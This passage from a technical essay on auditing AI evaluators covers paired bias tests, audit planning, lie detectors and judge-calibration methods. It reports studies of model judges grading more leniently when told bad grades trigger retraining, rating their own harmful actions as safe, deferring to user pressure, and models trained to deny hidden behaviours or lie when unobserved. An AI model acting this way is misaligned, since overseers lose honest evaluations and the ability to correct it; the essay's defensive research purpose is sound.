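2. Collect some cases and write two versions of each. In one the user agrees with the answer under review, and in the other the user disagrees. Every other word stays the same.
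3. Show the evaluator the two versions separately. A model judge can see each one in a fresh conversation. A person may remember the first version, so the two need to be weeks apart or go to different people.
4. Show some cases twice with no change at all, as a control.
5. Count the pairs in which the mark went up from the first version to the second, and the pairs in which it went down. If the feature has no effect, the two counts should be about equal.

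The test needs no answer key because the right answer is the same in both versions. In the model that splits a score into true reward, bias and noise, the true reward cancels when the developer subtracts one version's score from the other's:

$$y_m(x,a) - y_m(x',a) = \beta_m(x,a) - \beta_m(x',a) + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the contexts of the two versions. What remains is the change in bias, so an evaluator that is off by the same amount in both versions will pass.

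Right-or-wrong marks also give a minimum error rate, because when the two marks in a pair differ, one of them must be false. If the marks differ in 40% of pairs, at least 20% of the evaluator's marks across the two versions are false.

The control matters because honest evaluators also change their marks. If errors are independent, the example's honest rater, who is correct 80% of the time, would mark two identical copies differently in 32% of pairs.

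The control also catches an evaluator that step 5 would miss. Suppose a rater is correct 95% of the time for left-wing users and 5% of the time for right-wing users, and half of the answers under review are right. The rater marks half of the answers "right" in each version, because the changes from "right" to "wrong" cancel the changes from "wrong" to "right". But the marks change in about 90% of pairs, compared with about 10% in the control, so the developer should compare those two rates as well.

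### How many pairs

The usual way to compare the two counts is McNemar's test. It sets aside the pairs that did not change and works out how often chance alone would split the others so unevenly. Let $d$ be the share of pairs that change in either direction, and let $s$ be the net shift, which is the share that goes one way minus the share that goes the other. For an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the developer needs about

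$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{s^2}$$

pairs. The constant is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, and its two parts are the normal-distribution values for those two percentages.

For example, the pairs might differ only in whether a model judge is told that a bad grade will get the system retrained. If 10% of verdicts become more lenient and 5% become harsher, then $d = 0.15$ and $s = 0.05$, and the developer needs 471 pairs. With the same $d$, the developer would need 118 pairs for a net shift of 10 percentage points and 1,308 for a net shift of 3.

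Testing noisy evaluators takes more pairs. For a rater who changes 32% of marks anyway, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 1,000 pairs. If the two versions have to go to different people, the developer can't pair the marks, and detecting a fall from 35% to 30% takes about 1,400 marks on each version.

Running the test separately within each subject can greatly reduce the number of pairs needed. For example, a rater might be 95% accurate on routine answers whatever the user thinks, but mark contested answers "right" 95% of the time when they suit the user and 5% of the time when they don't. The developer needs seven pairs to detect this if all the answers are contested, but about 170 if the answers are a random mix in which a tenth are contested.

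A developer who tests 20 irrelevant features at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even from a perfect evaluator. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests removes most of that risk but nearly doubles the number of pairs needed to test each feature.

### What a pair cannot vary

A paired test would miss all three liars in the example because their marks depend only on the subject, and nobody can change a case's subject while holding the case fixed. A claim about unemployment and an arithmetic problem have different right answers, so subtracting one mark from the other no longer cancels the true reward.

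The nearest substitute keeps the reasoning and changes the labels. For example, the evaluator could check the same percentage in two copies of a table, one labelled as clinic visits and the other as crimes. This shows whether a political topic disturbs the evaluator's arithmetic, but finding out whether it tells the truth about crime requires checking its answers against the facts.

Someone also has to decide that a feature is irrelevant, and an edit can change more than the developer intended. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) rewrote entries from a large set of rated conversations in a more positive tone and rescored them with an open-source reward model. The rewriting made the model more likely to favour replies that human raters had rejected. A more cheerful version of a warning may also be less clear, which would justify a different score even if tone itself arguably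 shouldn't matter. Adding a sentence about the user or the consequences is safer because the answer under review doesn't change.

### Human raters

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed existing preference data and found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. This is some evidence that human raters reward agreement, but it is weaker than a paired test would give, because the responses in such data can differ in other ways too.

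Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on a different influence, the rater's own state. They suggest that raters under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation, especially when the prompt is about distress or loneliness. They describe how to test this hypothesis but report no data from raters. Other work has documented psychological strain among content moderators and people who label unsafe material. It is an open question whether the people who rank AI answers work under similar conditions, and whether strain changes their choices.

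In their example, 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes a rater 15 points more likely to prefer the validating answer. This shifts the pooled preference by 3 points, and hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. All of these values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among such raters.

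A developer can't vary a rater's mood by editing the case. The available data sets also usually lack direct records of what raters have seen or how long they have been working, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest estimating these from timestamps and the share of sensitive prompts in a rater's recent work. A developer who controls the assignments could also randomly give raters neutral or distressing work before they all judge the same comparisons. The paper's most direct prediction is that the preference for validating answers grows with a rater's cumulative exposure, but testing this requires records that only the companies hold.

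Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers online, and after each choice a new page showed them the answer they had picked and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

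About 40% of participants showed some sign of noticing the swaps, but those who described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards had not challenged most of their own swaps at the time.

Participants' justifications for the swapped answers were as long as those for their own answers and took as long to write. People who defend a choice they did not make are not lying, but the result counts against asking raters why they gave a mark as an easier alternative to the paired test.

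### Model judges when a verdict has consequences

Paired tests are easier to run on language models, because a fresh conversation carries no memory of the last one. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges grade a model more leniently when they know how a bad grade will affect it. Three judges, Qwen2.5-72B, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-V3, labelled each response in a fixed set of 1,520 as safe or unsafe. The responses ranged from plainly safe to overtly harmful.

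Only a short passage in the judge's instructions varied. The neutral version did not mention consequences. The other three each gave one consequence: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would get the model permanently withdrawn, or high scores would get it deployed to millions of users.

The largest drop came from the DeepSeek-R1 judge. In the neutral version it labelled 33.1% of the borderline responses from one safety benchmark unsafe. When the instructions said that high scores would lead to wide deployment, the figure fell to 23.3%, although Gupta and colleagues had expected that condition to make judges stricter. On a second safety benchmark, the share of borderline responses it labelled unsafe rose slightly under the same condition, from 34.9% to 37.2%.

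The typical effect is small. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two safety benchmarks, but averaging the figures in their full tables gives drops of 0.3 to 2.6. The share of responses labelled unsafe fell in 46 of the 72 comparisons in those tables, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10.

Each judge also saw each version only once, so the design lacks a control with identical copies. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, whose replies involved some randomness. Most comparisons had about 150 pairs, which by the formula above can reliably detect only shifts of about 9 points or more if 15% of verdicts change. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some comparisons were too small to test individually. The results support a slight tendency toward leniency in these three judges, all open models that newer ones have since overtaken.

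Gupta and colleagues searched the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before its verdicts for words about retraining, withdrawal, deployment or stakes, and found none in 4,560 judgements. A keyword search can miss an unusual phrase, but a developer who relied on reading the reasoning would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### Model judges and their own work

It is harder to test whether a judge favours its own answers. Comparing its scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers is not a paired test, because its own answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's score for its own answer with a trusted "gold" judgement of the same answer. *Play Favorites* (2025) also uses an independent judge, and adds a regression that allows for some judges being harsher overall. Both methods need an outside standard, so they lose the main advantage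 of a paired test.

Judges can also be biased against their own answers. *UDA* (2025) used several models to judge the same answers. Relative to the other judges, one model underrated its own answers by 38% and another overrated its own by 90%.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared the ratings that 10 models gave the same work when it was presented as the user's and when it was presented as their own. A chat model receives its conversation with each message marked as the user's or the model's, so the same piece of code can appear as something the user pasted in or as something the model wrote earlier. The tasks included reviewing code and assessing the risk of an action taken on a computer.

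Models tended to rate work as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own. When the code came from the user, the probability that a model rated a random working patch above a random failing one was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous message, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same message. The probability fell because the models inflated their ratings of bad patches more than those of good ones. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files when the change appeared as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when the user presented it, and 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. Giving models more room to reason did not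 consistently reduce the bias.

Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had actually written the work, and weak or absent when another model or a person had. A developer who tested a judge on stock examples, changing only the author's name, would therefore probably find no bias, even though the judge could still grade its own work too leniently in use. The two versions of each test example have to reproduce the conditions in which the judge will be used.

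### Pressure, personas and prompts

Wu also tried the swap on 15 model judges, using 200 pairs of answers. After a judge had chosen an answer and explained its choice, Wu calmly referred to the other answer as the one it had preferred. Nine judges accepted the swap at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time.

In a variant, the judge gave only its choice, so it had no earlier explanation to look back at. DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting swaps rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The paper's abstract emphasises this figure, but it was an extreme case. Only four of the 15 judges became significantly more likely to accept a swap, and six still caught nearly all of them. An earlier explanation in the conversation therefore helps some judges notice a swap and makes little difference to others. Judges were also more likely to accept a swap when their original preference was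 weak.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated the judge's choice but pressed it to reconsider, the median judge of 13 changed its verdict 91.4% of the time. This is direct evidence that judges defer to a stated view. The effect matters less for a pipeline that records the first verdict without challenging it, but a judge could face similar pressure if the case includes a user insisting on an opinion.

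Some judges are much steadier. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models check solutions under six personas, including a strict and a lenient examiner. When the models gave quick verdicts, Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across the personas, and Phi-4's by 0.55. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost about 10 points under the lenient persona because it started to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also reports that more capable judges change their scores less when only the scoring prompt changes, although every judge it tested changed somewhat.

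Steady average accuracy can hide large differences on hard cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of prompt, model and settings, which on average classified 96.5% of responses correctly. Yet two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed on 36.5% of the ambiguous items. Ambiguous cases also produced the largest shifts in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, so it makes sense to use a limited number of pairs on them. Because changing the model can change many of these answers, a developer who replaces a judge's model should repeat the tests.

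### Judges and assistants

Many studies of sycophancy test assistants, which answer a user's question, whereas a judge grades an existing answer. The same model can do both jobs, so a bias in one is a reason to look for it in the other, but doesn't prove it is there.

Studies of assistants often have the user push back with a question such as "Are you sure?" and count how often the assistant changes its answer. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Assistants agree more readily when the user states a belief at the start than when the user objects later, and more readily when the user says "I believe" than when the prompt attributes the belief to someone else. A developer could use both contrasts in paired tests of a judge.

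In their own experiment, Jain and colleagues varied the conversation history. For two weeks, 38 people used a chatbot for their everyday questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without a participant's history or a short profile drawn from it, and used a model judge to detect replies that found no fault with the user. Profiles increased these replies by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the history or the profile.

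Some of the effect did not depend on knowing the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%, after an artificial conversation that had nothing to do with the participant. A judge that scores hundreds of cases in one long conversation might also become more agreeable. The developer can test this by having the judge score the same case at the start of a conversation and near its end.

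The experiment also shows how hard it can be to find a feature that shouldn't affect the answer. A friend who knows somebody well might reasonably give them different advice, so a change in the reply is not always an error. Whether an answer contains a false statement doesn't depend on the reader's history, so the paired test is easier to interpret when the evaluator is judging facts than when it is giving advice.

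### Lie detectors

A paired test finds only the conditions that the testers thought to vary. It could miss, for instance, a judge or reward model that an attacker has corrupted to misjudge only inputs carrying a hidden mark. A lie detector might help in such cases, because it looks for signs that a model is saying something it doesn't believe.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models, which had seven types of hidden behaviour between them, to deny that behaviour when asked. A model of one type, "Contextual Optimism", gives uncritical praise to anyone who appears to be a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else. It denies that its feedback is slanted if a user asks. The researchers built such a model by giving an ordinary model written instructions, collecting its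 replies and training it on those replies without the instructions.

Contextual Optimism is a model that lies or tells the truth depending on who is asking. A paired test could expose it by presenting the same research proposal with two different introductions, but only if the tester thought to vary the employer named in them. The detectors examined the model's denials under direct questioning, not its praise.

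Each detector uses a different input. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies correctly identified and the share of honest statements correctly identified, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | What it reads | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | The model's written reasoning and its answer, which a second model checks for a contradiction | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |
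| Apollo probe | Activity inside the network while the model writes its answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activity inside the network as the model answers the question "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | How strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The figures are medians, except for the reasoning judge's first entry, which gives its scores on the two ordinary models that Cooney and colleagues built the liars from. The paper groups Contextual Optimism with three other types and reports no separate result for it, so the detectors' performance on that model alone is unknown.

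Part of the fall comes from the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm. The Apollo probe still had a 0.75 chance of ranking a random trained lie above a random honest answer, so it had some information that was lost at its threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe's decline seems to come from the model's training, because the probe still scored 0.85 on a model that was only instructed to hide what it knew about the user's gender.

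The reasoning judge's lead is partly an artefact of how Cooney and colleagues filtered their data. To make sure that their models really held the beliefs they denied, they removed any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, which favours a detector that reads the reasoning. The same detector would probably have missed the leniency in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, where the reasoning never mentioned the consequences. Lie detectors are not designed to catch an evaluator that sincerely holds a false belief.

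Asking a model about its own biases is also unreliable because models sometimes confess to biases they were not trained to have. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no training in Contextual Optimism, confessed to it on 8 of 40 questions. The two ordinary Qwen models made one false confession in total.

Cooney and colleagues instructed 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they knew. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. Capability was measured by a general intelligence index, not by size. The reasoning judge scored only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B but 0.92 on the much smaller Qwen 3.5 4B, which writes out its reasoning. The trend also covers only lies told on instruction. The models trained to lie all came from two closely related 27-billion-parameter models, so the experiment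 does not show whether lies learned in training also become easier to detect as models improve.

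## Planning checks against the truth

Neither scores nor paired tests can show whether an evaluator tells the truth about a contested subject. For that, a developer needs audits, in which somebody establishes the right answer to a single case without asking the evaluators. Audits take time and money, so the developer has to plan how many to run, in which contexts and on which cases. The developer also has to consider whether the evaluators can recognise an audit.

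### How many audits, and where

Suppose the developer audits cases at random and a lying region holds a share $\mu$ of them. The chance that $n$ audits all miss the region is $(1-\mu)^n$, which falls to 5% at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\mu)} \approx \frac{3}{\mu}.$$

A single audit inside the region is weak evidence about a rater, because honest raters are wrong on a fifth of contested answers. Five audits there are usually enough, since a rater who is correct 80% of the time has a 94% chance of getting at least three right, while a rater who is correct 5% of the time has a 0.1% chance. The table shows how many audits are needed for a 95% chance that at least one falls inside the region, and for a 95% chance that at least five do.

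| Region's share of cases | Random audits to reach it once | Random audits to reach it five times | Audits if the developer samples the region directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 89 | 5 |
| 1% | 299 | 913 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 9,150 | 5 |

A system that learns as it goes has to wait for enough audits to accumulate. At a 5% audit rate, which was enough in Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation, a region with 10% of the cases gets one audit every 200 cases on average. Five audits in that region take about 1,000 cases, or 10,000 if the region contains 1% of cases.

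Auditing an answer checks every rater who marked it, so six raters don't need six times as many audits as one. But with more raters, misjudging at least one is more likely. With five audits and a pass mark of three, the chance of classifying all six raters correctly is 83%. Lowering the pass mark to two raises the chance to 92%, and using nine audits with a pass mark of four raises it to 99%.

Five audits are too few to recognise a guesser, who gets three or more right half the time. Telling a guesser from an honest rater with about a 5% risk of error in each direction takes around 25 audits. Five audits still separate an honest rater from a liar fairly well if the auditor is wrong on 10% of contested answers. The honest rater then appears to be 74% accurate and gets three or more right 89% of the time, while the liar appears to be 14% accurate and does so 2% of the time.

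If the developer has a list of regions, sampling each one takes far fewer audits than sampling at random. Covering all 12 combinations of two subjects, two user opinions and three levels of stakes takes 60 audits at five each. But a fixed number of audits per region protects only against an evaluator that lies throughout a listed region. If an evaluator lies only about one company, which makes up 2% of the business cases, five audits of business cases will miss the lies 90% of the time. Paired tests can improve the list. If changing an irrelevant feature changes a verdict, the developer has reason to audit each value of that feature separately. The developer still needs some random audits to cover regions that nobody thought to list.

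### Which cases to audit

Checking an answer against the truth helps tell two raters apart only if they answered differently. If both are right or both are wrong, their records change by the same amount. One way to make fewer checks is to check only the answers on which raters disagree.

The six raters split three against three on 49% of contested answers but only 2% of routine ones, so contested answers make up 71% of the even splits. A developer who audits only even splits needs ten audits, instead of 89, for a 95% chance of covering five contested answers.

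However, auditing disagreements gives a distorted picture of the raters' accuracy. An honest rater is correct on only 27% of the routine answers that split the raters evenly, because the liars are usually right about routine answers and a tie typically requires most of the honest raters to be wrong. Someone who treated these audits as a fair sample would conclude that the honest raters lie about routine subjects.

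Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, give a principled version of auditing by disagreement. A forecaster predicts a series of yes-or-no outcomes from the advice of several experts, each with a weight, and decides after each prediction whether to look up the outcome. Let $x$ be the weighted share of experts who say "yes". Castro and colleagues work out the smallest probability of looking that preserves the standard guarantee on the forecaster's errors. When the weights change slowly, it is close to

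$$4x(1-x).$$

With six equally weighted raters, the forecaster would check the truth for every even split, 89% of four-to-two splits and 56% of five-to-one splits. To correct for checking some cases more often than others, the method divides each error it finds by the probability of a check, so an error on a case with a 10% chance of being checked counts ten times. If one expert is better than the rest by an expected margin $\Delta$ in every round, the number of checks over $n$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}/\Delta^2$.

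When all the experts agree, the formula gives zero. This is correct for Castro and colleagues' purpose, which is to do nearly as well as the best expert, because when every expert is wrong about a case, none of them has beaten the forecaster. But a developer who wants the truth most needs an outside check for unanimous errors, especially when all the judges are built on the same language model.

Part of the budget should therefore go to random cases. If 30 of 100 audits are chosen at random, there is a 96% chance that at least one falls in a region containing a tenth of the cases. A single unanimous error there is a strong warning, because six independent honest raters would all misjudge the same answer only about 6 times in 100,000.

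Audits can also fail to expose a yes-man. A yes-man passes every audit of a good output, so his record improves whenever the system does. Once the system is right 90% of the time, the yes-man is 90% accurate and looks better than the honest raters. Counting audits of bad outputs separately exposes him, because he fails all of them, but bad outputs become scarce as the system improves. If 10% of cases are contested and the system gets 10% of those wrong, wrong contested answers are only 1% of all cases, and it takes 299 random audits to be 95% sure of finding at least one.

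In Ghasemi and Crowley's method, an audit returns 1 if the action the system chose is good and 0 if it isn't, and an evaluator passes if their score is close to that number. A strict definition of "close" would fail an honest evaluator who correctly reports 0.8 for a good action, but pass a yes-man who reports 1.0. Comparing scores with the true reward would avoid this, but finding the true reward that precisely may take more work than a yes-or-no check.

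### Guarantees when the truth is scarce

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, asked how well a forecaster can do with a fixed number of look-ups. They found matching upper and lower bounds on the excess error, which is the number of errors beyond those of the best single expert. With $N$ experts, $n$ rounds and $m$ look-ups, the lower bound in the worst case is

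$$c\,n\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N-1)}{m}}$$

for some constant $c$. Dividing by $n$ gives the excess error per round, which depends on the number of look-ups but not on the number of rounds. Quadrupling the audits halves the excess error per round, whether the system handles ten thousand cases or ten million. Adding experts is cheap because their number enters only through a logarithm.

Very few look-ups are needed for the weaker goal of having the excess error per round eventually approach zero. Their number can grow just slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. The conference version of the paper, *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2004), shows that on the order of $(\ln n)(\ln\ln n)^2$ look-ups are enough for $n$ rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about 26 look-ups in a thousand rounds and 95 in a million. The result describes the long run, so it doesn't show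 that 95 audits would be enough for any particular system.

These results compare a forecaster with the best single expert, which limits their use against context-dependent liars. The best of the six raters is a liar with 86% accuracy, and a forecaster can match that accuracy while being wrong about nearly every contested answer. The developer can fix this by defining each "expert" as a rule that assigns one rater to routine answers and one to contested answers. There are 36 such rules, and the best of them uses a liar for routine answers and an honest rater for contested ones, which gives 93.5% accuracy overall. If the rules instead assign a rater to each of $k$ subjects, there are $6^k$ rules. The logarithm of that number is $k \ln 6$, so the number of audits needed for the same excess error grows roughly in proportion to the number of subjects.

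The guarantee in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* assumes instead that some fraction of the raters are reliable on every item. A reliable rater may be harsh or noisy but must rank items in roughly the right order. All other raters can behave in any way, so the theorem allows for context-dependent liars as long as enough other raters never lie. The guarantee does not apply if every rater lies about something. For example, if ten raters each lie about a different one of ten subjects, nine are honest on any given subject but none is reliable on every item. A developer could restore the assumption by applying the method to one subject at a time.

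The paper also shows that its method needs close to the minimum number of ratings from the manager. Unless the reliable fraction exceeds the fraction of items to be selected, no method can work with substantially fewer.

Gao and colleagues consider how many checks it takes to make raters honest, which is a different matter from identifying the dishonest ones. In their simple scheme, a trusted grader checks a student's mark with probability $p$, and the student gets a flat reward otherwise. Careful grading costs the student effort $c$. If a careful mark earns $g$ more than a careless one when somebody checks it, careful grading pays once

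$$p \ge \frac{c}{g}.$$

If careful marking takes effort worth 1 point to a student and earns 5 more points when the mark is checked, checking 20% of the marks is enough. Using peer prediction for the unchecked marks doesn't reduce that share in any of the schemes Gao and colleagues examined. Students could then all agree on a careless strategy, and the checks would have to draw them away from it. If unchecked marks earn a flat reward instead, students gain nothing by coordinating. The researchers had used this flat-reward scheme in a large class for three years and report that it worked well.

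The analysis assumes that a student follows the same strategy on every essay, which a context-dependent liar does not. If lying about a contested essay is worth 3 points to the student, the same arithmetic gives a checking rate of 60% for contested essays, and a uniform 20% rate would still leave the student better off lying about them. Incentives also work only on evaluators who respond to rewards. They can't change a sincere false belief or a model judge whose training has stopped.

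### Correcting a model judge with a few human labels

Many developers use audits to correct a judge's results instead of deciding whether to keep the judge. The usual method, prediction-powered inference, appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) among others. The judge marks every answer, people label a small sample of the same answers, and the estimate of the system's accuracy is

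$$\text{judge's average on all answers} + (\text{human average} - \text{judge's average})_{\text{labelled sample}}.$$

The term in brackets is the judge's bias on the labelled sample. If that sample is random, the correction is right on average for the whole set of answers, however bad the judge is, but it may be wrong for a particular subject.

Suppose a judge with a liar's error rates grades a system that is right 70% of the time on both routine and contested subjects. The judge marks 68% of routine answers and 32% of contested ones "right", or 64.4% overall. A large random sample of accurate labels shows that this is 5.6 points too low, and adding those points gives the correct total of 70%. If the developer adds the same 5.6 points to each subject, the estimates are 73.6% for routine answers and 37.6% for contested ones, although the true figure for both is 70%.

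Another common correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, can make matters worse. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers marked "right") and specificity (the share of wrong answers marked "wrong"):

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of answers the judge marks "right". Measured over all subjects, both rates are 86% for this judge, and the formula moves the contested estimate from 32% down to 25%. With the rates for contested answers alone, 5% and 5%, it gives exactly 70%.

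Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a failure of this type in real judges when two models marked two smaller models' answers to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The denominator in the formula, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a guesser and −0.9 for a liar on contested answers.

| Judge | Subject | $J$ on Gemma 3's answers | $J$ on Qwen 2.5's answers |
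|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges were much worse at biology, especially on Gemma 3's answers. In the severe case, reusing one set of error rates for both models reversed their ranking, and the confidence interval excluded the true result. The judges' $J$ stayed above zero, so they were weak in biology but not lying. The experiment still shows that a correction measured in one context can give wrong results in another, and that the context can include which model wrote the answer.

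Each correction needs its own human labels. The software package presented in Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Applying that minimum to each of the 12 combinations above would require 180 labels, three times the number needed to look for liars. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes the design of a judge panel as an accounting problem because every additional judge uses up labels for fitting and testing the correction.

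The same labels could score the system directly, without a judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares the two methods and finds that the corrected judge is more precise only in certain ranges of accuracy. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile if the squared correlation between its scores and the human labels is at least 0.4. When half the answers are right, the squared correlation is 0.36 for an honest rater from the example and 0.81 for a liar on either subject. So a liar is the more useful judge, as long as the developer corrects each subject separately and the method accepts a negative correlation.

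Some methods try to share labels across contexts. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) consistently improved on raw model judgements with few human annotations, but its small-sample version left out the features of each case, which are hard to use with so little data. Leaving them out reduces the number of labels needed, but the method then lacks the information to correct one subject differently from another. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) fits a separate correction for each task and leaves a joint correction across tasks as an open problem.

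*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) comes closest to correcting many subgroups at once. It treats each bias as a group of cases, such as comparisons where the first answer is longer. It then adjusts the judge's confidence until it roughly matches the human preference rate in every group and at every level of confidence. A developer can name the groups in advance, and the paper proves that the correction also covers an unnamed group if the judge's pattern of errors there can be recovered from the text's embedding. On five benchmarks, the method reduced errors in both named and unnamed groups and improved the judge's predictions.

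The bound on a named group's remaining bias has the group's share of cases in its denominator, so a contested subject that rarely comes up gets weaker protection. For unnamed groups, the paper constructs a judge that always reports 50% confidence and is perfectly calibrated overall, but can be off by 50 percentage points on a group that makes up a tenth of the cases. Naming the contested subject removes that danger, but doesn't help if the human labellers share the judge's false belief, because the method corrects the judge towards human preferences, not the truth.

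### When the cheap checks cover only the honest cases

All of these methods need audits inside the lying region, and those may be the hardest audits to get. A developer who has checked an evaluator on thousands of sums and found it honest has learned little about its views on politics. The argument runs as follows:

1. The developer can cheaply audit only some cases, such as sums, programs that either run or fail, and claims about public records.
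2. The evaluator may be honest on those cases and false on others.
3. The developer doesn't know of any link between its accuracy on the two kinds of case.
4. Therefore an honest evaluator and a context-dependent liar could pass the cheap audits equally often, and a clean result doesn't show which of them the developer has.

An evaluator's honesty could depend on how easily its claims can be checked. A deliberate liar risks more where somebody can expose the lie. A sincere evaluator may have lost its false beliefs about arithmetic because people kept correcting them, but retained those about politics because nobody could settle the matter. Training that used answer keys would have improved a judge only on subjects that have them.

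The weakest premise is that behaviour on checkable cases has no link to behaviour on other cases, because many flaws appear in both. A judge that favours longer answers will probably favour them in mathematics as well as in politics, so a clean result on varied checkable cases is real evidence against that flaw, but not against one whose cause is absent from those cases, such as a wish to please users on political questions. In the example, audits of the easily checked cases would even favour the liars.

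One option is to pay experts to check a few hard cases. If a routine check costs $1 and an expert check costs $200, five expert checks cost as much as 1,000 routine ones and reveal far more about the contested subject. This works only if the experts don't share the evaluator's bias and can establish the answer. Where well-informed experts remain divided, an expert check only adds another opinion.

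The developer can also store an evaluator's mark and check it once the answer is known. For example, an evaluator may have to judge a claim about last month's unemployment before the official figure comes out. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* mentions related work by Paul Christiano in which raters predict the quality of an item and then observe it. Such checks take little work but are slow, so a system may train on false marks for months before the outcomes arrive. They also can't cover questions that no later event will settle, and a liar may feel safest lying about those.

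A third approach is to plant errors. An expert confirms the figures in an answer on the contested subject, then the developer changes one figure and gives both versions to the evaluator. The developer knows which version is false, so one expert check can support several test cases. A yes-man fails on the altered versions, and an error that supports the user's opinion can expose a sycophant. The unaltered versions are necessary too, because an evaluator that marked everything "wrong" would catch every planted error.

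Planted errors can test an evaluator on the contested subject, but they don't cover all of it. An evaluator may notice a wrong figure and still approve a misleading argument built on correct figures. Catching every planted error is therefore stronger evidence of how the evaluator handles similar errors than of how it handles the subject as a whole.

If an evaluator can recognise a check, the check measures only how the evaluator behaves when it is being checked. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, the manager rates items only after all the raters have submitted their marks, so the raters cannot adapt to the manager's ratings. A developer can likewise choose which cases to audit after the marks arrive. Planted errors have to go out with the ordinary cases, before any marks arrive, so they must look like those cases.

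## Learning where each source can be trusted

An audit settles only one case, so to use the evaluators on other cases, a developer needs a rule that applies the audit's result to similar cases but not to different ones. Ghasemi and Crowley propose an algorithm called CESA-LinUCB (Contextual Epistemic Source Alignment with a linear upper confidence bound). Their earlier method gave each evaluator one weight for all subjects, while CESA-LinUCB predicts a new weight for each case from the case's features.

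### One round of CESA-LinUCB

The learner keeps two kinds of record. For each evaluator $m$ it has a list of numbers $\phi_m$, one per feature of the context, which determine the trust it places in that evaluator. Only audits change them. For each action $a$ it has a matrix $A_a$ and a list $b_a$, which summarise the scores that the action has received. A round has five steps:

1. *Predict trust.* The learner sees the context $x$ and gives each evaluator a trust score $\hat w_m = \sigma(\phi_m \cdot x)$, which lies between 0 and 1.
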